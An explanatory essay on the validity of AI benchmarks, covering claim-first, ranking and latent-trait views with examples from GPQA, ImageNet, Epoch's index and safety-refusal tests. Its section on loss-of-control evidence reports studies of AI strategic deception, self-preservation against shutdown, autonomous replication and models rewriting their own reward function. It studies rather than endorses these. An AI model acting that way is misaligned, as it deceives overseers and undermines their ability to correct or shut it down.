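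Borsboom made an earlier version of the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He complained that theorists had stretched "validity" to cover nearly every question about a test, while many researchers used it only to ask whether a test measures what it should. He thought this question had a yes-or-no answer, and that how accurately the test measures was a separate matter. He was also puzzled by Messick's idea that validity can apply to attributes that aren't real, since nobody can measure something that doesn't exist.

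Part of this dispute is about what "valid" means. Borsboom wouldn't tell a school to adopt a chatbot just because it had done well on a test that was valid in his sense, since he treats validity and adoption as separate questions. But his definition also has practical consequences. If harmlessness is only a convenient name for several unrelated habits, no test of it can be valid in his sense, though Kane's approach could still support a release decision based on good evidence about each habit. Stewart and colleagues found that refusals reflect more than one tendency, so harmlessness could really be such a name. Borsboom's definition doesn't require harmlessness to be a mechanism inside the model, however, because he allows an attribute to explain differences between people without being a cause within any one of them.

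A causal definition calls for experiments as well as correlations. Researchers could train a model to refuse more often and check that its score rises, then train it only to apologise more and check that the score stays the same. This would be far easier with models than with people. The company's scorer would fail the second check, but the test would still be valid for refusal by Borsboom's definition, because real refusals raise the score too. The company would have a valid test and a figure that was eight percentage points too high, so validity in this sense is too weak a guarantee for anyone deciding on a release. His definition is more useful as a challenge to people who make claims about constructs, because they have to explain why they think there is a single thing to measure.

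### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues turned the claim-first view into a procedure for AI evaluation. They note Borsboom's dissent but agree with the *Standards* that validity depends on the claim. They disagree with Messick, who treated every kind of validity as part of construct validity, and follow Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that his view undervalues tests that are simply useful. If Olympiad scores reliably predict marks in college linear algebra, a college can use them for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what Olympiad problems measure.

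The evaluator first names what the claim is about and decides whether it is a criterion or a construct. The evaluator then checks whether the test measured it. If the test measured something else, the evaluator must work out whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct. The wider the gap between what the test measured and what the claim is about, the more evidence the claim needs.

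If a model does well on Mathematical Olympiad problems, the claim that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook is about a criterion. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the step reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve advanced techniques, including linear algebra. That reason is weaker than it sounds, since the problems are meant for school pupils and few require linear algebra. But the claim is easy to check without a theory of mathematical ability. Someone can give the model the exercises, or see whether Olympiad scores predict textbook scores across many models.

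The claim that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert has no such check. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad scores are weak evidence of any of them. To support the claim, researchers would have to say what reasoning consists of, show that different tests of it agree, and rule out memorisation. Salaudeen and colleagues offer the comparison as an illustration and didn't test either claim.

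A fuller example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, even though the non-experts can use Google.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Object of the claim | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | The criterion that the test measures | The questions cover the three subjects, and the result holds for new questions |
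| The model would do well in a PhD qualifying exam | A different criterion | GPQA scores predict exam results |
| The model can diagnose patients | A different criterion, by way of scientific and medical reasoning | The two kinds of reasoning are related, and tests of them predict correct diagnoses |
| The model has general reasoning ability | A construct | Scores agree with other tests of reasoning and differ from tests of knowledge or memory |

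The GPQA paper gives fairly good evidence for the first claim. For the second, Salaudeen and colleagues found no comparison with graduate exams. The third is riskier than it looks because it depends on several inferences, and a model could fail at any of them. For example, a model might reason well about physics but badly about symptoms, so a hospital would do better to test it on diagnoses. For the fourth claim, the comparison with people who can use Google is meant to separate reasoning from knowledge, but those people also faced time limits, which may partly explain their lower scores.

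The amount of evidence required should also depend on what could go wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept less evidence of reasoning in a model that plays puzzle games than in one that decides which patients doctors see first.

### Why a flawed test can still support a narrow claim

Researchers can't build a new benchmark for every claim, so Salaudeen and colleagues ask what people can conclude from the imperfect ones that already exist. Their answer is to judge each claim separately, because a flaw in a benchmark weakens only the claims that depend on the flawed part.

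The company's 200 prompts are all blunt messages, which seriously weakens the claim that the model is safe but not the claim that it refuses blunt messages. The scorer counts apologies as refusals, which weakens both claims because both depend on the scorer. Contamination also weakens narrow claims. If a model memorised the GPQA questions during training, its score shows only that it answered those questions, not that it can answer new ones of the same kind.

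This flexibility is risky because a company can always defend a score by narrowing the claim. "The model refused 196 of our 200 prompts, according to our scorer" is true whatever the test's faults. But if the company releases the model, thousands of people will send it disguised requests, so the company still needs evidence about how the model handles those requests when deciding whether to release it.

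### The evidence for loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to a much more serious claim. The paper is about the danger that developers will lose the ability to reliably predict or steer a system, particularly one that seeks power and resists correction. Loss of control is one of four systemic risks that companies must assess under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

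They took eight properties from published accounts of how loss of control could happen, then looked for experiments on each. They chose 19 studies, partly for their influence on debates about AI safety. Some studies bear on more than one property, so they made 25 judgements. The searches ended in August 2025, and the studies cover models released up to mid-2025.

Three of the researchers independently rated each study's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if most ratings were "proceed with caution", the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the evidence pointed. If most were "reasonable", it was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers then combined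 the studies on each property. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean "unlikely".

Uuk and colleagues left out criterion validity because there are no established measures to compare these tests with. They left out consequential validity because they were judging claims about models, not uses of the results. To see how much their strictness affected the findings, they worked out what stricter and more lenient raters might have concluded.

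| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
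| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward used in training) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
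| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No property reached "highly plausible". Strategic deception has the broadest support and is the only property that stricter raters would still call weakly plausible. The evidence on autonomous replication conflicts. One study reported that models could replicate, while another tested the component tasks and found that models fell short.

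External validity was the most common weakness. In the 25 judgements, it was never rated as reasonable and was rated as insufficient once. For example, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in scenarios where a harmful act was the only way for the model to protect its goal. A model that chose the harmful act may have been trying to preserve itself, but it may also have been playing a role or treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve.

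The labels hide important differences between studies. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in under 1% of cases, and further training didn't eliminate it. Because one clear case is enough to show that something is possible, the study is strong evidence that such training can lead to tampering, but much weaker evidence about how often tampering will happen in ordinary use. The framework is well suited to separating these two claims, but Uuk and colleagues give the study a single label. They acknowledge a similar problem with "speculative", which can apply both to a positive result in an artificial setting and to a study that found nothing.

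The verdict on goal misgeneralisation depends on one study, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that the behaviour in it may have been random or inconsistent. Yet goal misgeneralisation gets the same label as persuasion, for which there are two studies, including a randomised trial.

Situational awareness shows another problem with the rules. Stricter raters would be more confident that models lack it, even though higher standards of evidence ought to make people less sure. This is probably because they would discount the positive studies but not the strongest negative one. That study shows only that certain models failed certain tasks. Those models were more than a year old by October 2026, so the verdict is a poor guide to newer models. Uuk and colleagues warn that assessments like theirs may lag behind the most capable systems.

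For the most dangerous properties, better evidence may never be available. A fully realistic test of replication would mean letting a model try to copy itself across the open internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore treat weak evidence as a reason to investigate further rather than to dismiss the risk. This fits the claim-first view, since deciding to keep watching for a danger requires much less evidence than predicting that it will occur.

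### Who has to supply the evidence

An obvious objection to this view is that it leaves judgments to people who can't make them. A hospital that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines might see that one model has an excellent GPQA score. To judge whether the score is relevant, the hospital would need to know what the test questions cover, whether the model saw them in training, and whether models with high scores give patients good answers. But it has no access to the training data and may not employ anyone who knows what to ask. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* raises the related concern that theorists of educational testing have concentrated on the interpretations and uses that developers intend, although the people who receive scores can have trouble interpreting them as intended.

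Salaudeen and colleagues reply that everyone shares the responsibility, including those who build tests, run them, make claims and act on them. They want these groups to keep revising claims as new evidence comes in, but concede that the groups have different incentives and seldom coordinate. This doesn't help the hospital much, because if everyone is responsible for the evidence, each group can wait for another to provide it.

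AERA and its partners divide the work more clearly. Test developers must supply evidence for the uses they intend, anyone who proposes a new use must supply evidence for it, and users must judge the evidence in their own setting. GPQA was never offered as a test of advice to patients, so its developers don't have to supply the hospital with evidence for that use. The company that makes the chatbot must supply it if it markets the chatbot to hospitals, but a hospital that adopts a general chatbot on its own initiative must do most of the work itself.

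The claim-first view is harder to apply when a company only hints at a claim. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2024 announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presented GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. That label is a claim about a construct, so on the claim-first view Anthropic should have evidence for it. But the framework doesn't prevent a company from avoiding this duty by publishing only the score and letting readers draw the conclusion themselves.

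Users can do some checks without the company's help. The hospital could write 200 questions of the kind its patients ask and have pharmacists mark the answers. It would learn more about everyday use from this than from GPQA. But even if all 200 answers were safe, the Wilson interval would still include rates of dangerous answers up to nearly 2%, which is far too high for a service that answers thousands of patients. A company with records of millions of conversations could estimate the rate much more precisely. The objection is therefore strongest for rare and serious harms, for which only the company may have enough data.

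Judging the test as a whole wouldn't solve the hospital's problem either. Even if an expert panel certified that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, the hospital wouldn't know whether the chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names. It would need the same evidence about patients' questions, and someone to pay for it, whichever definition of validity it accepted.

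## The case for using benchmarks only to rank models

A laboratory that has trained a model in two different ways needs to know which version is better and whether the same version would win on another test. It doesn't need to know what a score of 98% means. On the ranking view, benchmarks are good for comparisons like this, and people make mistakes when they treat the score as a measurement of something. A benchmark doesn't have to capture an abstract trait if models rank in the same order elsewhere.

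Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks benchmarks worked because the order of the models carried over to other data even when the scores did not. He makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that introduces his book on the subject, and calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He accepts almost all the criticism of benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming, narrow the research agenda and reinforce social biases. Statisticians advise researchers to lock a test set away, because anyone who uses it repeatedly may end up fitting models to its quirks, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark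 Art* (2026), an interview with him, presents them as fundamentally broken but fixable.

### Shared tasks as an engine of progress

The statistician David Donoho argued in 2017 that machine learning has succeeded mainly in fields that systematically used the *common task framework*, in which researchers work on the same public data and a shared test ranks their results. According to *Pre-read*, a set of course notes on benchmarks, the framework began in a programme of DARPA, the American military research agency, after language technology had lost credibility. A shared test allowed DARPA to compare systems without first settling what it means to understand speech. According to Quanta Magazine, the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on DARPA's first speech benchmark in 1987, and this result helped bring on a long slump in AI research.

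This history is some evidence against the concept-first view. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) observe in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that the field advanced even though researchers built datasets without any clear theoretical framework. But Donoho's pattern doesn't establish that shared tests caused the success. Shared tests are easiest to write for problems whose answers are plainly right or wrong, and machine learning may simply progress faster on those problems. Better evidence comes from experiments that check whether the models that win on one test also win on another.

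### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known version, a model has to choose the right label from 1,000 categories. A neural network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals in 2012, and researchers then competed on the same images for most of a decade. They had good reason to worry that newer models were better only at those images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the original source, from about the same period, and gave crowdworkers the original instructions. Existing models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on 10,000 of the new images, a loss they equate to about five years of progress, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

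| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the more accurate models lost less on the new images. If years of competition had merely fitted models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Reusing the test may still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out, but that wouldn't affect the order. The models that changed places at the top of the table had scores too close to tell apart.

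Recht and colleagues suspect that their new images were slightly harder. They made three test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying how readily crowdworkers had to recognise the object for a photograph to be included. The labels were correct in all three, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest, roughly the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the post-AlexNet neural networks they tested. A claim that a model "recognises 80% of objects" therefore depends on a detail of the selection procedure that most readers would never notice.

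Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a far more drastic change in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could manage, matching it only in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each. The categories were unrelated to ImageNet's, and the images came from a web crawl. Software assigned the images to categories by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs on the dataset from scratch. They set an equal tuning budget for every design in advance, so that they couldn't keep adjusting one until it ranked where they expected.

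All nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. The best design scored about 60% on ImageNot and 85% on ImageNet, while AlexNet scored about 40% and 57%, so the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that researchers would probably have made the same progress if they had spent the decade competing on ImageNot.

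However, nine milestones from a decade of research are easier to rank than nine models released in the same month, and Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that designs with similar accuracy can have overlapping error bars. They also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which the ranking didn't carry over cleanly to some smaller, older image datasets, although the correlation was strong. Because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design, their result concerns which design to choose, and a buyer can't use it to tell whether a finished model will keep its rank when the images change. They also warn against extending the result to the use of scores as measures of capability.

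A ranking also becomes less informative as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a more careful set. The two rose together among weaker models but were less closely related among stronger ones, some of which matched the careful labels better than the original labels did. On MNIST, an old test of handwritten digits, models now reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which leaves almost no room to rank them. Repeatedly adding items that current models get wrong may not solve this, because progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds, according to a proof by Hardt's group reported in Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

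### How an order can outlast the scores

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how this could happen, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each model has a skill $s$, and each image has a difficulty. The difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty, the model's accuracy on the whole test is

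$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability. Take two models with skills of 1 and 0.5, and a test with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. They score 76% and 64%. On a harder test, with $\mu = 0.5$, they score 64% and 50%. Both scores have dropped a long way, but no choice of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can put the less skilled model ahead.

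Random labelling errors don't harm the ranking, for a similar reason. Suppose the answer key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong 10% of the time. A model that is right on 90% of the questions will score 82%, and one that is right on 80% will score 74%. Hardt's group has shown that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for benchmarking is to collect one label per item and spend the money saved on more items. This policy would worry someone who wanted to know a model's true accuracy.

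But the errors have to affect all models alike. In the refusal test, the company's scorer counts an apology as a refusal, so a model that apologises and then gives the forbidden instructions will rank above one that gives them without apologising. The argument also depends on a single skill determining the results, which is much more plausible for naming objects in photographs than for everything people do with a chatbot.

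### What changed with language models

Researchers who competed on ImageNet generally trained their models on the same images, so a higher score usually reflected a better method. Language models are trained on huge collections of text that differ between companies and are often secret, so one model's training data may include thousands of exam-style questions and another's very few. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. It differs from contamination because the training data need not include any of the test questions, and they don't regard it as malpractice, but it still distorts comparisons. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of computing power. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues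 adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same trend.

Hardt compares this to choosing between a good student who hasn't revised and a weaker one who has crammed. His solution is to let everyone revise. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, on each benchmark's own practice examples before testing them. They did this for 24 benchmarks and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed with Kendall's tau,

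$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where each pair is two models that both benchmarks rank. Without the preparation, $\tau$ averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better roughly 24% of the time. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or disagreement about 12% of the time. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, one of them GSM8K, it went from 0.55 to 0.84.

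Among *base models*, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, the order apparently existed before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured how well these models predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning, and the resulting order closely matched the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. This suggests that fine-tuning did not create the agreement by making the models more alike. The evidence is weaker for models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use, because their average $\tau$ was only 0.51.

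The method is hard to apply to the models that matter most. Zhang and colleagues tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters, many newer benchmarks come without practice examples, and some companies don't readily let outsiders fine-tune their models. Hardt and colleagues think those companies should change their policy, but an auditor with a deadline can't wait for that.

Train-before-test ranks models by their potential after preparation, but a hospital or school usually needs to know whether a model is ready for use. Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary testing for that purpose. If the company fine-tuned every model to refuse harmful requests before running its refusal test, it would erase the differences it wanted to find. Potential matters for safety, however, when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone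 could then fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose.

Hardt also sees a problem in the shortage of people who can grade the strongest models' work. Automated judges tend to favour their own answers, and this kind of error does change how models rank. Statisticians can correct for it with a few human labels, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

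### When the weights decide the winner

ImageNet had one task, but a language model can attempt almost any task, so someone who wants a single ranking has to combine results from several tasks. For example, a school might compare two chatbots on solving mathematics problems and on refusing harmful requests.

| | Problems solved | Harmful requests refused | Average with equal weights | Average with 70% on mathematics |
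|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| Model B | 75% | 80% | 77.5 | 76.5 |

With equal weights, B ranks higher. If mathematics counts for 70%, A ranks higher. The order flips when the weight on mathematics passes four-sevenths, or about 57%, and more test questions wouldn't help the school decide how much mathematics should count.

The school could average the models' ranks instead of their scores, but then adding other models can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weaker models that the school doesn't intend to buy. They come third and fourth on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, so its average rank becomes 2, and B ranks first with 1.67.

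Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which tasks are voters and models are candidates. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. In experiments on seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks, they found that the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. A broad collection of tasks covers more of what people do with a model, but its overall ranking is likely to be less stable. Train-before-test would help here, since the weights given to tasks affect the overall ranking less when the tasks rank models similarly.

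### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, merges scores from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch relies on overlaps. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, their scores on B link A and C. Epoch borrowed this method from educational testing, where the same problem arises when schools compare pupils who sat different exams.

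The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles the one that Recht and colleagues used for images:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which is its ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together using only the scores, not release dates or computing power. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML are benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. The same improvement in ECI, from 140 to 150, should raise a model's score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

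Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and every other model scored relative to those two. Epoch AI says that a score means nothing by itself but that differences between scores are meaningful, and that in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This claims more than a ranking does, since you can't tell from a ranking alone whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses it to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations, which might occur if AI began to automate AI research.

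Ranking all models on a single scale makes sense only if benchmarks largely agree, and they agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. A model can still be unusually good at one thing. It might have an ECI of 155 overall but do as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, and a highly specialised model can get a low overall score even if it is excellent in its own field.

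The statistical fit removes the need to choose weights by hand, but Epoch still chooses the benchmarks. If it added twenty coding tests, models good at coding would probably rise. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates scores from one subject at a time to show how much the selection matters. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, an independent version, uses a larger set of benchmarks, drops eight that people find easy, and gets different values. It also adds human baselines, though it calls placing people and AI systems on one axis "arguably quite objectionable".

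Some of the scores come from model developers, who may report only flattering results. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would inflate their models' ECI scores. A high ECI doesn't establish that a model can do a given job. Epoch has examined that question separately by grading models on its own staff's work.

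### Safest of the five, or safe enough

A laboratory choosing between two training methods can always pick the better one, but a company deciding on a release may need to reject every model it has. Suppose the company runs its 200 harmful requests on five models, and the new one comes first with 98%. It may be the safest of the five and still fail too often for a public chatbot. If all five almost never failed, even the one in last place might be safe enough, though the ranking would be the same. The school has this problem too, since model B refuses more harmful requests than model A but still grants one in five.

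Safety rankings also may not carry over from one test to another the way ImageNet's did. The benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared ranked models similarly on fraud but not on privacy, so a company would have to check each kind of harm before relying on the ranking.

The best reply is that a ranking can support a decision about safety if one of the models has a known record. Suppose the company has run an older model for a year, reviewed a large sample of its conversations, and found a rate of harmful answers that it and its regulator can accept. If the new model does better on several refusal tests, and those tests have ranked earlier models in the same order as their rates of harmful answers in use, the company has good reason to expect an acceptable rate from the new one. It doesn't have to believe the 98%, because its evidence about how often harm occurs comes from the conversations,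 and it uses the benchmarks only to compare the models.

This works best for a modest update to an existing product. A much more capable model may attract different users, and its harmful answers may help them more, so it could cause more harm even if it gives such answers less often. The same reasoning can apply to dangerous abilities, where a lower rank is reassuring. If specialists have examined one model thoroughly and found that it can't help anyone build a weapon, a model that ranks well below it on relevant tests probably can't either. But a company that has just trained the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to compare it with.

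## The case for inferring traits statistically from many scores

Epoch's index gives each model one number, on the assumption that this number accounts for its scores on 41 benchmarks. On the latent-trait view, researchers should test that assumption. They collect many models' answers to many items and work out how many hidden (latent) traits would explain which models pass which items. They don't have to define a trait such as harmlessness first, or trust that a benchmark measures what it is named after. Two tests with different names probably measure much the same thing if they rank models in nearly the same order. If models' results on half of a test's items follow a different pattern from their results on the other half, the test's average mixes two things.

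Statistical inference of traits starts with a grid of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls this grid the response matrix. The company's 200 replies fill a single row. Nobody can tell from one row whether the model is unusually strict or the prompts were unusually easy to refuse.

### Ability minus difficulty

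Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, treats each cell of the grid as the outcome of a chance event. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that a model passes an item depends only on the model's ability $\theta$ minus the item's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

In a refusal test, passing means refusing, so "ability" is a tendency to refuse and a difficult item is one that few models refuse. Suppose a model has an ability of 1. A blunt request for a poison recipe has a difficulty of −2, so the model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 3 and it refuses 95% of the time. The same request inside a short story has a difficulty of 2, which is 1 above the model's ability, so it refuses only 27% of the time. A stricter model, with an ability of 2, would refuse the blunt request 98% of the time and the disguised one 50%.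 The disguised request therefore separates the two models by 23 percentage points, compared with 3 for the blunt one.

Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed grid of scores most probable. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty does not change that probability.

If every model answers every item, the Rasch model adds little to a plain average. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.99 between Rasch scores and average scores on one dataset, and both ranked the models identically. The Rasch model is more useful when models have answered different items, because it adjusts for how hard each model's items were.

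Items also differ in how sharply they separate models. A second parameter, *discrimination* ($a$), multiplies the difference, as the slope does in Epoch's formula, so the exponent becomes $-a(\theta - b)$. If $a$ is 3 for the disguised request, the two models refuse it 5% and 50% of the time. If $a$ is 0.5, they refuse it 38% and 50% of the time, and the item is weak evidence of which is stricter. A negative $a$ means that stronger models do worse on the item, which is often a sign of a wrong answer key.

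An item is most informative about a model that has an even chance of passing it. The standard measure of an item's information is $a^2P(1-P)$. With $a = 1$, this is 0.25 for an item the model passes half the time and about 0.02 for one it passes 98% of the time. So 16 requests that the company's model grants half the time would place it on the scale about as precisely as the 200 blunt ones did. In *adaptive testing*, software therefore picks each new item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. But the company wants to know how often the model will grant a blunt request. To estimate that from the 16 requests, the company would have to trust the exact shape of the curve far from any of its data.

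Some items call on more than one trait. With two traits, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + d)}}$$

where $d$ reflects how easy the item is. Suppose a question about social stereotypes also takes careful reading, with a weight of 0.5 on fairness, 1.5 on reasoning, and $d = 0$. A fair model that reads poorly (2 on fairness, −1 on reasoning) passes 38% of the time. A less fair model that reads well (−1 and 2) passes 92% of the time. Anyone who took the score as a measure of fairness would choose the wrong model.

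### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis starts from correlations between whole tests. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, a shared trait, or *factor*, may influence performance on both. Each test has a *loading* on each factor, which measures how strongly they are connected. When there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and a test with a loading of 0.1 should barely correlate with either. Researchers look for a few factors that reproduce all the observed correlations reasonably well, and attribute the rest of each test's variation to error or to something specific to that test.

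The analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Factor analysis produces a table of loadings but doesn't name the factors, so the analyst looks at which tests load on each factor and names it after what they seem to have in common.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

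In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used both methods on safety tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where two of the four researchers work, published the study in August. They gathered 5,255 items from eight benchmarks and collected one reply for each available pairing of an item with one of 192 models. Each benchmark's own scorer marked the replies. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model one ability estimate per benchmark, and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete scores.

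A single factor explained 47% of the variance in those abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
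| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Phrase matching |

The evidence for refusal strictness is the most convincing. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a company that reports both is mostly reporting one result twice. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests only look harmful. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, and averaging the two scores hides this. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones averages 67.5%, and so does one that refuses 60% and answers 75%.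 Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined score involves a choice about how to value the two outcomes, and that evaluators should justify that choice.

The other two factor names are less well supported. Each factor depends on two benchmarks, only one of which was built to test what the name describes. AdvBench tests refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but it groups with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only ones scored by phrase matching, in which software looks for set phrases in the reply, so "contextual harm" may partly be a tendency to use certain phrases. Rescoring both sets of replies with a language model would help to settle this. If the correlation of 0.58 between the two benchmarks fell sharply, the scoring method would be the more likely reason they group together.

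Even the number of factors is uncertain. One version of parallel analysis supports three and another supports two. When the researchers fitted several traits directly to the individual items, one standard criterion also favoured two. They regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion, and describe their factor names as summaries that are "not necessarily validated constructs". Finding at least two factors is enough to reject a single safety score, but it doesn't justify writing a factor name such as "contextual harm" into regulation.

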